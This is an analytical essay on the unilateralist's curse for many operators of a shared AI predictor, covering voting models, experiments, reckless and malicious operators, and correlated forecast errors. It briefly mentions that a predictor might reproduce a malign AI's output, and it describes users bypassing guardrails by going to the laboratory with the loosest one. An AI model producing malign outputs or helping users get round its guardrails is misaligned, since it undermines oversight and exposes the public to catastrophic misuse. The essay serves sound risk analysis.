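If errors are normally distributed, a large group can be nearly certain of making the right choice. Suppose an action's value is either 1 or −1, with equal probability, and each of 15 agents acts only if their estimate is above 1.75. At least one agent acts 4.4% of the time when the action is bad, and none acts 2.1% of the time when it is good. With 1,000 agents and a threshold of 3.5, both error rates are below 0.4%. An estimate of 3.5 is about 1,100 times as likely if the action is good than if it is bad, and at least one of the 1,000 agents will almost certainly get an estimate that high if the action is good.

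On these assumptions, well-meaning operators could avoid nearly all the harm without communicating. But the assumptions are hard to meet, because they require a very high estimate to be strong evidence that the action is good. In practice, such an estimate may come from a programming mistake or a missing factor. Among a thousand laboratories, at least one has probably made such a mistake, and the threshold would not stop it from acting. Operators who consult the same predictor may also share errors, which neither model accounts for.

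The agents must also know N. If 1,000 agents use the threshold of 1.75 because each believes that only 15 can act, someone takes a bad action 95% of the time. An operator may be able to count the other laboratories in a licensing scheme, but it can't easily count everyone who has downloaded an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public).

### How people behave in experiments

The forum post cites Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, as evidence that people reason strategically. They gave groups of three or six people a jury-like problem under majority or unanimity rule, and let some groups talk before voting. Under unanimity, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. According to the post, the theory predicts whole groups' decisions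 less well. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, which used larger juries, adds to later evidence that people vote strategically, but generally less than Feddersen and Pesendorfer's theory predicts.

Other experiments show how hard the reasoning is. *Cognitive Limitations* (Niederle and Vespa, 2023) describes one in which the experimenter draws a ball at random from a jar of seven red balls and three blue ones. A participant and two computers vote on its colour, and the participant wins a prize if the majority is right. One computer always votes red, and the other always votes for the true colour. The participant's vote matters only if the computers disagree, which happens only when the ball is blue, so voting blue is always best. Only about 15% of participants did so.

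That rose to 54% when the experimenters explained that the vote would count only if the computers disagreed. In an earlier version of the experiment, about three quarters voted correctly when they could see that the computers had disagreed. But when the same people went back to voting without seeing the computers' votes, only 20% got it right. Esponda and Vespa (2014) conclude in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory* that people have trouble learning from a hypothetical event, though they can learn from the same event once it has happened.

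An operator considering a unilateral action is in the hypothetical position, because it doesn't yet know whether anyone else will act but has to ask why nobody else would have. The experiments suggest that directly prompting people to consider this would help many of them, but nearly half would still make the same mistake.

*It Only Takes One* is the most direct test of the curse, with eight experiments on 1,518 people. Some were economic games for members of the public, and others presented scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, and lawyers and judges. In each, everyone who could impose an outcome had the same goal but different information. People often acted when their own information made the action look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. As expected under the curse, they therefore acted too often. But they also avoided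 being solely responsible for an unexpectedly bad result, which partly offset this tendency.

These experiments are better evidence about well-meaning operators than the jury experiments, because they test the same kind of decision and include AI researchers. People may still act differently when a real project and years of work are at stake than they do in scenarios. An operator who can act anonymously or spread the decision across a large organisation might also fear sole responsibility less.

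Experience may improve people's judgement. The forum post also cites a 2003 study of federal auctions in which firms avoided the winner's curse impressively well. Firms that bid repeatedly can learn from their losses, but an operator deciding whether to take a potentially catastrophic action may never have faced a similar choice, and a mistake may leave nobody able to learn from it.

### Do institutions already manage the curse?

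Even if individuals reason badly, the society around them may catch their mistakes. Armstrong (*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, 2016) accepts the mathematics but argues that existing institutions already manage much of the problem. A single city is unlikely to start cooling the planet over the world's objections, because countries settle such matters through long negotiations, which also make them share information and compare their estimates.

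In Armstrong's most detailed example, many researchers use software to search for drugs, and one researcher's software finds a promising malaria drug but warns of possible side effects. Armstrong thinks this researcher should almost certainly pass the molecule on, despite the risk of the curse, because later tests are there to find side effects. Markets likewise benefit from entrepreneurs who try ideas that most people think will fail, even though most of those ideas do fail.

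The strength of this protection depends on whether operators have separate reviewers or share one. Suppose each operator has its own independent reviewer, who catches 99% of harmful actions. With V* = −1, the chance that a given operator makes the mistake and its reviewer misses it is 0.16%. The chance that a harmful action gets through is then below 1% with five operators, but 80% with 1,000. If one agency reviews the action for everyone and catches it 99% of the time, the chance is never more than 1%, however many operators apply. This only works if operators must submit the action to the agency and abide by its decision.

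Armstrong identifies three areas where people shouldn't rely on existing institutions. The first is tail risks, which are small chances of extreme harm. Societies seldom experience such disasters, so they prepare badly for them. Armstrong's example is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous to study them. When critics warned of an escape or bioterrorism, researchers pointed to internal reviews and reviews by colleagues with similar priorities, but these were designed for ordinary laboratory hazards. The second area is weak regulation. In the 1920s, for example, companies added lead to petrol, and governments had no effective way to control pollution. The third is new technology, which governments seldom regulate in advance.

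Armstrong wrote that future AI, though not the AI of 2016, would belong to all three areas. A powerful non-agentic predictor fits this description, but his argument may not apply to all its uses. It would apply to a hospital that asks the predictor about new drugs, because the hospital would still have to put them through clinical trials. A laboratory that used unguarded access to design and release a self-spreading organism might never need anyone's permission.

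### Has acting alone mostly done good?

Another objection is that the world needs more unilateral action. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points to people such as Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands when most of them saw no need, and Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape. It also notes that a 2013 draft of Bostrom and colleagues' paper admitted the principle of conformity might imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. The published paper dropped Galileo but kept a similar case, Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the history presumably thought leaking it was wrong.

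Bostrom and colleagues concede that following their principle throughout history might not have made things better, but they add that people may remember lone actors' successes more readily than their failures. The result may also depend on whose opinions count. A vote among officials with security clearance would probably have stopped Ellsberg, but a vote that included the public might not have.

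Their main reply is that the curse can be real even if unilateral action has done more good than harm. In the past, deference to authority and fear of punishment held people back, often too much, so the curse may have pushed the amount of unilateral action closer to the right level. They suggest that this restraint has weakened in science, which now rewards people for being original and first. The forum post counters that the old pressures are still strong, because dissenters risk lawsuits and lost promotions, people defer to their friends, and better ways of doing things are hard to find. It also argues that a general principle of conformity would slow progress almost everywhere.

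The curse concerns people who want the same thing and disagree about how to get it, so some of the post's examples don't test it. A commenter pointed out that Galileo and the Church had different values, and that many of the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in the conduct the papers exposed. Tubman's opponents wanted to keep people enslaved. Semmelweis is a better example, since the doctors who rejected handwashing also wanted their patients to live.

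In the model, the objection would be right in some cases. Suppose nine out of ten proposals are good, with a value of 1, and the tenth has a value of −1. If any of five agents can act alone, the average value per proposal is 0.84, compared with 0.74 if one agent decides for everyone. Letting everyone act is better here than leaving the decision to one agent, because five agents almost never miss a good proposal. Majority voting does slightly better, at 0.87, though a real vote would also take time. Now suppose the bad proposal is ten times as harmful but just as easy to misjudge. The average value is then 0.32 if anyone can act, 0.60 if one agent decides and 0.84 if the majority decides.

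A good historical record therefore supports unilateral action only where the worst mistakes are about as large as those in the record. Commenters on the post disagreed about whether the worst mistakes are still that size. Some argued that new technology increasingly lets individuals cause irreversible, worldwide effects. Another replied that people in every age could have said the same, and that earlier inventions such as gunpowder had not led to really bad outcomes for humanity as a whole. However, a self-spreading organism might let one person do worldwide damage, which gunpowder didn't.

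The post accepts the need for caution about sharing weapons technology but considers altruists at most a minor factor in that risk, because people already understand the danger. This is less reassuring for a general-purpose predictor, since some of its riskiest uses would look like public health or environmental work. One example from Bostrom and colleagues is the gene drive, a technique that makes nearly all of an organism's offspring inherit an altered gene instead of the usual half. It could stop mosquitoes from spreading malaria, but it could also damage genetic diversity, and scientists disagree about whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

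Operators can keep much of the value of dissent without acting alone. A commenter on the post recommended that people "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", partly because agreement among people who reached their conclusions separately is stronger evidence than agreement among people who copied each other. A laboratory that believes a gene drive would save lives could publish its reasons, try to persuade the others, and wait for their agreement before releasing any mosquitoes. If the reasons describe a dangerous method, it would also need their agreement before publishing.

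## What if the deciding operator is reckless or malicious?

A laboratory that waits for the others' agreement before releasing its mosquitoes wants the same outcome as they do and accepts that it might be wrong. Another might agree with the others about the risks but release its mosquitoes anyway because it cares less about genetic diversity. Someone at a third laboratory might want to cause damage.

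### Mistakes, values and malice

Bostrom and colleagues recount that in 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. At first he vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he told colleagues because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, and this led to Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, because he had come to believe that he had overestimated the German threat.

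Many of the project's other scientists had also justified their work by the danger of a German bomb. But they carried on after Germany's defeat, as Bostrom notes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). They knew as well as Rotblat did that the German threat was gone, so many of them probably differed from him in their values or in how much risk they would accept.

The unilateralist's curse assumes that everyone wants the common good, so strictly it covers only mistaken estimates. It applies only partly when operators differ in values or risk tolerance. The operator most willing to act still decides, and adding operators still makes it more likely that someone acts. But the operators no longer share a standard for judging whether the group acts too often, and the most risk-tolerant may be satisfied with the result. With malicious operators, the argument shows only that each additional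 operator adds another chance of harm.

A well-meaning operator who learns that it is the most optimistic of a thousand has good reason to doubt its estimate, which could change its mind. Learning that it is the most risk-tolerant of the thousand gives a reckless operator no such reason, because its estimate may be the same as everyone else's.

### How reckless is the most reckless operator?

If risk tolerance is normally distributed, the most tolerant of 10 operators is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. With 100 operators this rises to 2.5, and with 1,000 to 3.2. That is slow growth, but it matters a lot if people's tolerances differ by large factors. Suppose a typical laboratory would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe for the sake of an important project, and each standard deviation multiplies the acceptable chance by ten:

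| Number of operators | Most tolerant operator, in standard deviations above the mean | Chance of catastrophe it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 16% |

The factor of ten is invented, and a smaller one would make the table much less alarming. But if operators differ at all in tolerance, the one who decides is less typical when there are more of them.

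Differences in tolerance also make honest mistakes more dangerous. In the earlier model, twenty laboratories had a 2.7% chance of taking an action whose harm was three times as large as a typical error. If each laboratory also adds a personal bonus or penalty to the action's value, which averages zero and varies as widely as the errors do, the chance that someone acts rises to 29%, even though the average laboratory is no more reckless. If the laboratories then pool their evidence until they all know the action's true value, the chance falls back to 2.7%. Further discussion of the facts can't reduce this remaining risk, because it comes only from differences in what the laboratories value.

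Competition can make an ordinary operator reckless. The Manhattan Project's scientists calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom imagines that they had instead found a 1% chance of ignition and needed ten more years to settle the question. They would have strongly preferred to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would finish first. A laboratory with 999 rivals could face similar pressure even if none of its staff likes taking risks.

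### When the keenest actor sets the level for everyone

Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, considers cooling the planet with reflective particles, which might cost only about eight billion dollars a year, an amount a single country could afford. Countries want different amounts of cooling, and if the others can't reverse it, the country that wants the most decides for everyone. Weitzman calls this country the dominant free driver. The problem is the opposite of the one economists usually worry about, in which free riders benefit from something without paying for it and the group provides too little. The free driver need not be mistaken, since a country threatened by floods may need more cooling than its neighbours.

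In Weitzman's model, a country loses λ for each unit of cooling above the level it prefers and 1 − λ for each unit below. He suggests λ = 3/4, which makes a unit too much three times as bad as a unit too little. Suppose five equally populous countries want 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 units. If the last one acts alone, the combined loss is:

0.75 × (9 + 8 + 7 + 6) = 22.5

With no cooling, the loss would be only 0.25 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 10) = 5. The best level is 2 units, where the loss is 3.5. In this example, forbidding cooling is therefore much better than letting anyone do it, though Weitzman points out that the free driver's choice can sometimes be better than no cooling.

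Weitzman's remedy is an unequal vote. Raising the level takes at least a share λ of the votes, and lowering it takes at least 1 − λ. In the example, λ is three quarters. Four of the five countries vote to go from 1 unit to 2, which is enough. Only three vote to go from 2 to 3, which is too few. Only one votes to go back to 1, which is less than the one quarter needed, so the level stays at 2. Weitzman proves that this rule always finds the best level if everyone weighs the harm of too much against the harm of too little in the same way. He also admits that his proposal is almost surely naive, because countries have rarely agreed to be bound by international votes.

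Operators could use the same rule to set the threshold of a shared guardrail, so that loosening it would require three quarters of them, but tightening it only one quarter. This would restrain a reckless laboratory only if someone could enforce that threshold.

### Free driving in the laboratory

Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020), in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, tested whether people behave as Weitzman's model predicts. They ran six sessions at the University of Bologna, each with 24 students who worked in teams of two. After practicing in groups of two teams, the students played 15 rounds in groups of six teams, and each team chose how much to produce in every round. The instructions never mentioned the climate.

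Two teams in each group did best if total production was 2, two if it was 6, and two if it was 10. Each team received 150 points per round, then lost 4 for each unit it produced and 10 for each unit by which the total missed the team's ideal. The teams that wanted 10 therefore had a reason to keep producing until the total reached 10, since they gained a net 6 points from each unit they produced. The whole group would have earned most with a total of 6.

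Total production averaged 9.8, and the teams that wanted 10 produced 86% of it. The groups earned 82% of the possible maximum. The free drivers earned about 65% more than the teams that wanted 2.

In half of the sessions, teams could also produce negative amounts, which cancelled out what others had produced. The average total was 5.97, almost exactly the best level of 6, but the groups earned only 34% of the maximum. Because teams couldn't predict how the others would respond, the total was exactly 6 in only 4% of rounds, zero or less in 23%, and 15 or more in 16%. All three kinds of team, including those that wanted 6, earned less than when nobody could cancel anything. Letting operators undo each other's actions may therefore be a poor substitute for an agreement, even where an action is reversible.

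This experiment is good evidence that conflicting preferences alone can produce too much of something, because every team knew all the payoffs and had nothing to misjudge. It is weaker evidence about how real operators would behave. The students earned about 20 euros each, couldn't talk to other teams, and had no laws or retaliation to fear. The free drivers also got what they wanted, while an operator that causes a catastrophe may suffer from it too.

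### The weakest guardrail

Protection can also depend on whoever does the least. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, writes the amount of such a good as:

X = min xᵢ

Here xᵢ is what person i contributes, and X is what everyone gets. Hirshleifer had introduced these weakest-link goods two years earlier with the example of a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each inhabitant builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke and floods the whole island. Guardrails can work the same way. A user refused by 999 laboratories can still get an answer from the one with the loosest guardrail.

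Weakest-link goods are in one way easier to provide than other shared goods, because people who contribute nothing lose their own protection too. Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* discusses a simple version in which two people can each contribute 1, and each receives 2 if both do. Contributing is worthwhile for anyone who thinks the other is more likely than not to contribute.

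This becomes harder to sustain in a large group. Suppose the benefit requires contributions from all of 1,000 operators, and each is 99.9% likely to contribute. The chance that the other 999 all contribute is only 37%, so a careful operator that contributes can expect to end up worse off. With ten operators, the chance that the other nine all contribute is 99%. An operator in the large group may have other reasons to keep its guardrail, such as protecting its own users, but it can't count on the guardrail making everyone safer.

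Brooks objects that Anarchia is a poor example, because an islander can build a dyke around their own land. If two people share a square island equally, each must build three sides' worth of dyke instead of two, but the dyke works whatever the neighbour does. A city can likewise test its own water without relying on any laboratory's guardrail. The weakest guardrail matters most for harms that people can't protect themselves from individually, such as a fast-spreading disease.

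### How many people would want a catastrophe?

A loose guardrail is most useful to people who want to do harm. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it. He imagines a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make from everyday materials. Almost nobody would want to destroy a city, but a few people might do so out of hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity. If enough people had the means, those few could destroy hundreds of cities.

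Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million wants mass destruction and can't be deterred, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. This figure is an assumption, and there is little evidence for any particular number. Such people probably do exist, since both the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda tried to get nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks they would probably have used them. But past attacks are a poor guide to how many there are, because most people who might have wanted mass destruction never had the means to attempt it. A first attack could also increase the number by giving others the idea.

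In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that researchers have paid little attention to who belongs to the residual, and that its membership changes. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of its members, so opposing totalitarian movements and deradicalising people could shrink the residual. His main illustration is an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Because the example is fictional, it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

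Bostrom doubts that reducing the number of people willing to attack would help much. He suggests that halving it might lower the risk from an easily available weapon by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a catastrophe would require. Suppose 10,000 people are willing to attack, and the number required is equally likely to fall anywhere from 1 to 10,000 on a logarithmic scale, so that a number from 1 to 10 is as likely as one from 1,000 to 10,000. Halving the number of willing attackers to 5,000 would prevent a catastrophe only if it required more than 5,000 attackers, which has a probability of about 7.5%.

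Reducing the proportion of would-be attackers helps much more when few people have access. Suppose one attacker is enough, one person in a million would attack, and 1,000 laboratories each give 100 people unguarded access. The chance that at least one of these 100,000 people would attack is 9.5%. Halving the proportion of would-be attackers reduces it to 4.9%. If ten million people had access, halving the proportion would reduce the chance only from almost 100% to 99.3%. Bostrom himself thinks screening laboratory staff could help in the first few years of a dangerous technology, while using it still takes special skills or equipment.

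These figures are calculated as if people with access were a random sample of humanity. Those people may be safer than average, because laboratories check references and colleagues notice odd behaviour, or more dangerous, because people who want to cause a catastrophe will look for access. Either way, the number of laboratories understates the number of people who could misuse a predictor, since one employee may be able to do so without the laboratory's approval.

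### Early warnings about AI

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) applied similar reasoning to AI in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. They warned that when many people have access to a powerful technology, one of them is enough to cause great devastation, and that recklessness can be as dangerous as malice. In their example, a research team wants to publish an AI system with biological research abilities because it could save lives. The team can publish even if no other team thinks the benefits outweigh the risks, so the least risk-averse team may decide for everyone.

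The example also shows how a reckless team can enable malicious operators, even if the team itself never does anything harmful with the system. Once the team has published it, anyone with the right hardware can become an operator, including people no laboratory would have hired.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) makes a case for predictors that resembles the one for Scientist AI. It argues that it is easier to train a model without hidden goals if its only task is prediction, and that carefully steering such models is the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman abilities from them. One way to steer a model is to give it an observation and ask what would follow. For example, an operator could tell it that a researcher has started a project and ask what the researcher would have written a year later. The paper's main safety concern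 is that the model might predict the output of a malign AI instead of a human's. But a malicious operator could also misuse the technique by choosing a harmful project.

Grey and Segerie (2025) add in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that AI could let one motivated person do work that once took teams of experts and significant resources. This would remove an important safeguard, since someone planning a catastrophe would no longer need to recruit experts who might refuse or report them. More members of the apocalyptic residual could then act on their wishes.

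### Which remedies work on whom?

Advice and shared evidence can correct a mistaken operator, but they can correct only a reckless operator's errors of fact. They can make a malicious operator more dangerous if the discussion reveals a method. Penalties can restrain reckless operators, as well as malicious ones who have something to lose, such as extortionists. But Bostrom argues that deterrence is inadequate against the apocalyptic residual even if the police were certain to catch every attacker.

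The remaining option is prevention, and Bostrom's most extreme example is a world in which everyone wears cameras and microphones that software monitors for signs of an attack. He says very little about its dangers, which he considers well known. For biology, he also suggests the narrower option of having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting everyone buy a DNA synthesis machine. The equivalent for a predictor would be to have few operators and many users, so that most malicious people would have to get their questions past a guardrail they can't change.

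Nobody can reliably tell in advance which operators are malicious, because malicious operators have every reason to seem well-meaning. Measures against them therefore have to apply to careful operators too.

| Remedy | Mistaken operator | Reckless operator | Malicious operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and shared evidence | Often works | Corrects only errors of fact | Doesn't work and may help them |
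| Voluntary caution | Works if operators know roughly how many others could act | Unlikely to be adopted | Doesn't work |
| Vote among operators | Usually works | Works if enforced | Works only if enforcement stops the act in time |
| Penalties | Encourage more checking | Work if large and likely enough | Deter only those with something to lose |
| Screening | Can test competence | Can catch some | Can catch some, and helps most while few people have access |
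| No unguarded access | Works if the guardrail does | Works if the guardrail does | Works if the guardrail does |

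## What changes when all operators consult the same predictor?

The unilateralist's curse depends on operators making different mistakes. Twenty laboratories that judge an action separately will do so, but if they all ask copies of one predictor and believe its answer, they will all make the same mistake, if any. Bengio and colleagues specify that their Predictor is stateless, meaning its answer depends only on the current question, so every copy gives the same number for the same question.

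### One mistake instead of twenty

Suppose each operator's error has a shared part, which comes from the predictor, and a private part, which comes from its own judgement:

error of operator i = √r × S + √(1 − r) × eᵢ

S and all the eᵢ are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. Each error then has a variance of 1, as before, and any two operators' errors have correlation r. A single operator still mistakes a harmful action with V* = −1 for a good one 15.9% of the time, whatever r is. For a given S, only the private parts vary, so the operators' chances of refraining multiply as they did in the basic model. Averaging over S gives:

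P(someone acts) = 1 − E[F((1 − √r × S) / √(1 − r))^N]

Here F is the cumulative normal distribution and E is the average over S.

| Correlation r | N = 5 | N = 20 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 97% | almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 65% | 96% |
| 0.9 | 26% | 34% | 51% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |

In the last row, N has no effect. When all operators hold the same estimate, the highest estimate is also the average and the lowest. Either everyone thinks the action is good or nobody does, so adding an operator doesn't raise the chance of error. Bostrom and colleagues similarly argue that perfectly rational agents would escape the curse if they all reached the same estimate.

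Operators who all follow the same predictor still have the 16% error rate of a single decision-maker, compared with 1.3% for five operators who average independent estimates. Sharing a predictor also makes operators miss more good actions. If V* = 1, the chance that all five refrain rises from 0.01% at r = 0 to 1.5% at r = 0.5 and 16% at r = 1.

Partial sharing does little to protect a large group. At r = 0.9 the private part of each operator's error is small, but the largest among a thousand operators is typically more than three standard deviations above average, which gives a 51% chance that someone acts.

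### Accuracy only delays the curse

A good predictor would also have the separate benefit of making errors smaller. If errors stay independent but halve in size, the effect is the same as doubling the harm to V* = −2. The chance that someone acts then falls to 11% with five operators and 37% with twenty, but it is still 90% with a hundred. Better accuracy means it takes more operators to produce the same risk, but each additional operator still increases the risk. If the operators also share one estimate, the chance stays at 2.3%, the same as for a single operator, however many there are.

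Suppose the predictor's forecast is perfect, but each operator only half believes it and settles on the midpoint between the forecast and its own independent estimate. The forecast adds no error, so each operator is left with half the error of its own estimate. On these figures, the chance that at least one of a hundred well-meaning operators takes the harmful action would still be 90%.

### Asking the right question

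Sharing a predictor helps operators only if they ask it about harm to others. A laboratory with a gene drive for mosquitoes might ask only whether the altered gene will spread and whether malaria will decline. The answers could be honest and encouraging, but the laboratory would still be relying on its own estimate of the damage to other species, which would be no more reliable than before.

Operators also need to ask comparable questions. One laboratory may ask about harm within five years and another about harm within fifty, or one may add unpublished field data, and their answers can then differ even though all of them are honest. Leaving out field data would be a mistake because they are real information, but differences in wording bring back the private errors that sharing a predictor was supposed to remove. An operator keen to go ahead could even recreate the curse inside one laboratory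 by rewording a question five times and keeping the most reassuring answer.

### Do people follow AI advice?

Even when operators ask the predictor the right question, they still have to act on its answer. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 employees in South Korea to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products. Participants then saw one of two AI-generated recommendations, one aggressive and one conservative, and could change their choice. About 81% changed it, nearly all of them towards the recommendation, but on average they moved only about halfway. Overall, 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried through to the final portfolios. Adding a short explanation made no detectable difference, which is a little discouraging for designs in which the predictor can show its reasoning.

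*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) found similar weights in a forecasting game with 69 participants. When participants saw advice from one source, they gave it a weight of 0.55 to 0.65 and gave the rest to their own first guess. When they saw advice from two AI systems, one described as their employer's and the other as their personal assistant, they gave the assistant's advice a weight of only 0.28. In ten further rounds, participants had to type a short code within a few seconds to see the assistant's advice, and 20 of the 69 never obtained it.

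If these results carry over to laboratories, a shared predictor would weaken the curse but leave much of it in place. About a fifth of Choi and colleagues' participants didn't change their portfolios. If four of twenty operators also ignore the predictor, there is a 50% chance that at least one of them will take the harmful action.

But the comparison is loose, because the pension recommendations came from 2024 models, the advice in the forecasting game was written in advance, and neither task involved harm to others. People do seem willing to take AI advice on moral questions. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett) found that language models persuaded participants as much as human advisers did in everyday moral dilemmas, although participants rated the humans as more trustworthy. Laboratories that had seen a predictor proved right hundreds of times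 might trust it far more than the participants in these studies trusted the AI advice they received. Even so, trust matters most among the operators with the most optimistic estimates, who also have the strongest reason to think a warning is wrong.

### How alike are the forecasts already?

Operators might also use different predictors, but with current language models this would make less difference than one might expect. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

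Part of that correlation arises because Spiro measures error as the difference between the forecast and what happened. Two forecasters who both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads have identical errors however it lands, though neither has made a mistake. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the related point that models that all succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more than a simple baseline predicts, even if they don't influence each other. So 0.77 is probably too high an estimate of r.

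Spiro also tested whether language models had pulled human forecasts towards their own, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT. People's forecasts did move towards the models', but Spiro could explain this by their movement towards the truth. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it is weak evidence against such an effect. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) did find some convergence in people's choices, which became less distinct from one another when people delegated them to AI agents. The effect was smaller when the agents were personalised.

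Correlated errors can ruin a group's collective judgement without removing the curse. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, a 2026 experiment with AI agents, the errors of agents running the same model had a correlation of about 0.68. The usual formula for the number of independent forecasters that such a group is worth is:

N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

If ten agents' errors have a correlation of 0.68, averaging their estimates helps only as much as averaging 1.4 independent estimates. A market of ten honest agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent, which was right 70.2% of the time. But the 1.4 figure understates the risk when anyone can act alone. If V* = −1, the chance that at least one of ten operators with this correlation acts is 44%, compared with 29% for two fully independent operators.

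### When the shared forecast is wrong

An honest predictor can be mistaken. Bengio and colleagues list insufficient data, poor starting assumptions and limited computing power as possible causes, and every copy would have the same flaw. With twenty operators and V* = −1, an average of 3.2 operators misjudge the action, however correlated their errors are. If their errors are independent, a few operators are usually mistaken. If they share one estimate, all twenty are mistaken 16% of the time and otherwise none are.

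Whether sharing a predictor is an improvement depends on how the harm comes about. If one release of a self-spreading organism is enough to cause the harm, the twentieth adds little, and sharing helps a great deal. But suppose twenty water companies are considering a new treatment that will eventually corrode their pipes, and the region can cope unless at least fifteen adopt it. The chance that at least fifteen do is less than one in 100 million if their errors are independent, but 16% if they share an estimate.

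A shared mistake can also get past the checks meant to catch it. If a laboratory goes ahead because the predictor underestimates a harm, a guardrail that uses the same predictor will probably let the action through, and so will an outside reviewer who consults another copy. Voting becomes less useful too. At r = 0.5, averaging the estimates of a thousand operators still leaves an 8% chance of taking the harmful action, while independent errors would leave almost none. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gives an example in which 90% of a population take their opinion on some topic from the same guru, so acting on what looks like a broad consensus means following one person.

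Economists and computer scientists call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with planting a single crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that it can do harm even when nothing unusual goes wrong. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same list of candidates, using either their own evaluators or a shared algorithm that is more accurate. The firms choose one after the other, in random order. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. If both use their own evaluators, the second firm adds an independent judgement, which can improve hiring more than the algorithm's extra accuracy would. Under fairly general conditions, there is a level of algorithmic accuracy at which each firm does best to use the algorithm whatever the other does, yet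 both would hire better people if neither used it.

Operators who face the curse all judge the same action, so this result doesn't apply to them directly. It applies better to choosing research projects, because laboratories that rank projects by the same forecasts may all neglect the same good one.

Raghavan has since become less worried about monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that human errors are correlated too. Hiring managers, for example, tend to overrate attractive candidates. They also argue that a shared algorithm can combine the information that separate algorithms would have used. In their simulations, the best hires came from a shared algorithm that averaged every firm's independent estimates. Separate estimates did almost as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*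 (2026) likewise finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models. Both results are reassuring about hiring, where a firm can recover from a bad choice, but they are much less informative about a single action that nobody can reverse.

Scientist AI is a little like Hedden and Raghavan's combined algorithm because it averages over many theories, but it tests all of them against one dataset. A second predictor with different data could be valuable even if it were less accurate. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can add more to a group than a stronger one that repeats the group's existing forecasts.

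However, operators have to combine the forecasts before anyone acts. Suppose ten operators have ten independent predictors, each with errors of the original size. If each operator follows its own predictor, the chance that someone takes the harmful action is 82%. If they average the ten forecasts and all abide by the result, the chance is 0.08%.

Operators can protect their own judgement in a similar way, by writing it down before they see the predictor's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared giving people AI advice with a procedure in which a person and an AI system judge separately and a second person settles any disagreement. This procedure was more accurate than giving advice in all ten datasets. In the paper's mathematical model, however, simply accepting the advice can be better when the AI is more accurate than the people, as a powerful predictor may well be.

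### The same answer in different hands

Suppose a laboratory has engineered a fungus to break down crop waste and asks the predictor whether it would also destroy living wheat. The predictor gives a probability of 0.6. A well-meaning laboratory would cancel the release, but a saboteur who asked the same question would learn that the fungus has a 60% chance of destroying the crop.

The saboteur gains most by comparing plans. Suppose one of ten plans has a 60% chance of success, the other nine have a 5% chance each, and the saboteur can't tell them apart. A random choice succeeds 10.5% of the time. With honest forecasts, the saboteur picks the best plan and succeeds 60% of the time. A careful laboratory could use the same ten forecasts to avoid the most dangerous project.

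The predictor's mistakes also affect well-meaning and malicious operators in opposite ways. If it wrongly returned 0.05 for the fungus, the well-meaning laboratory might release it, while the saboteur would probably not use it. Making the predictor more accurate therefore makes well-meaning operators safer and malicious ones more dangerous.

Sharing a forecast doesn't restrain malicious operators either. A thousand well-meaning laboratories that see 0.6 all hold back because none of them wants the wheat to die, but saboteurs would all choose the fungus. This would make them more predictable, and defenders could ask the predictor the same questions and prepare for the most likely attack. But that helps only if a defence exists and they can build it in time, and a saboteur could then ask which plan works best against it.

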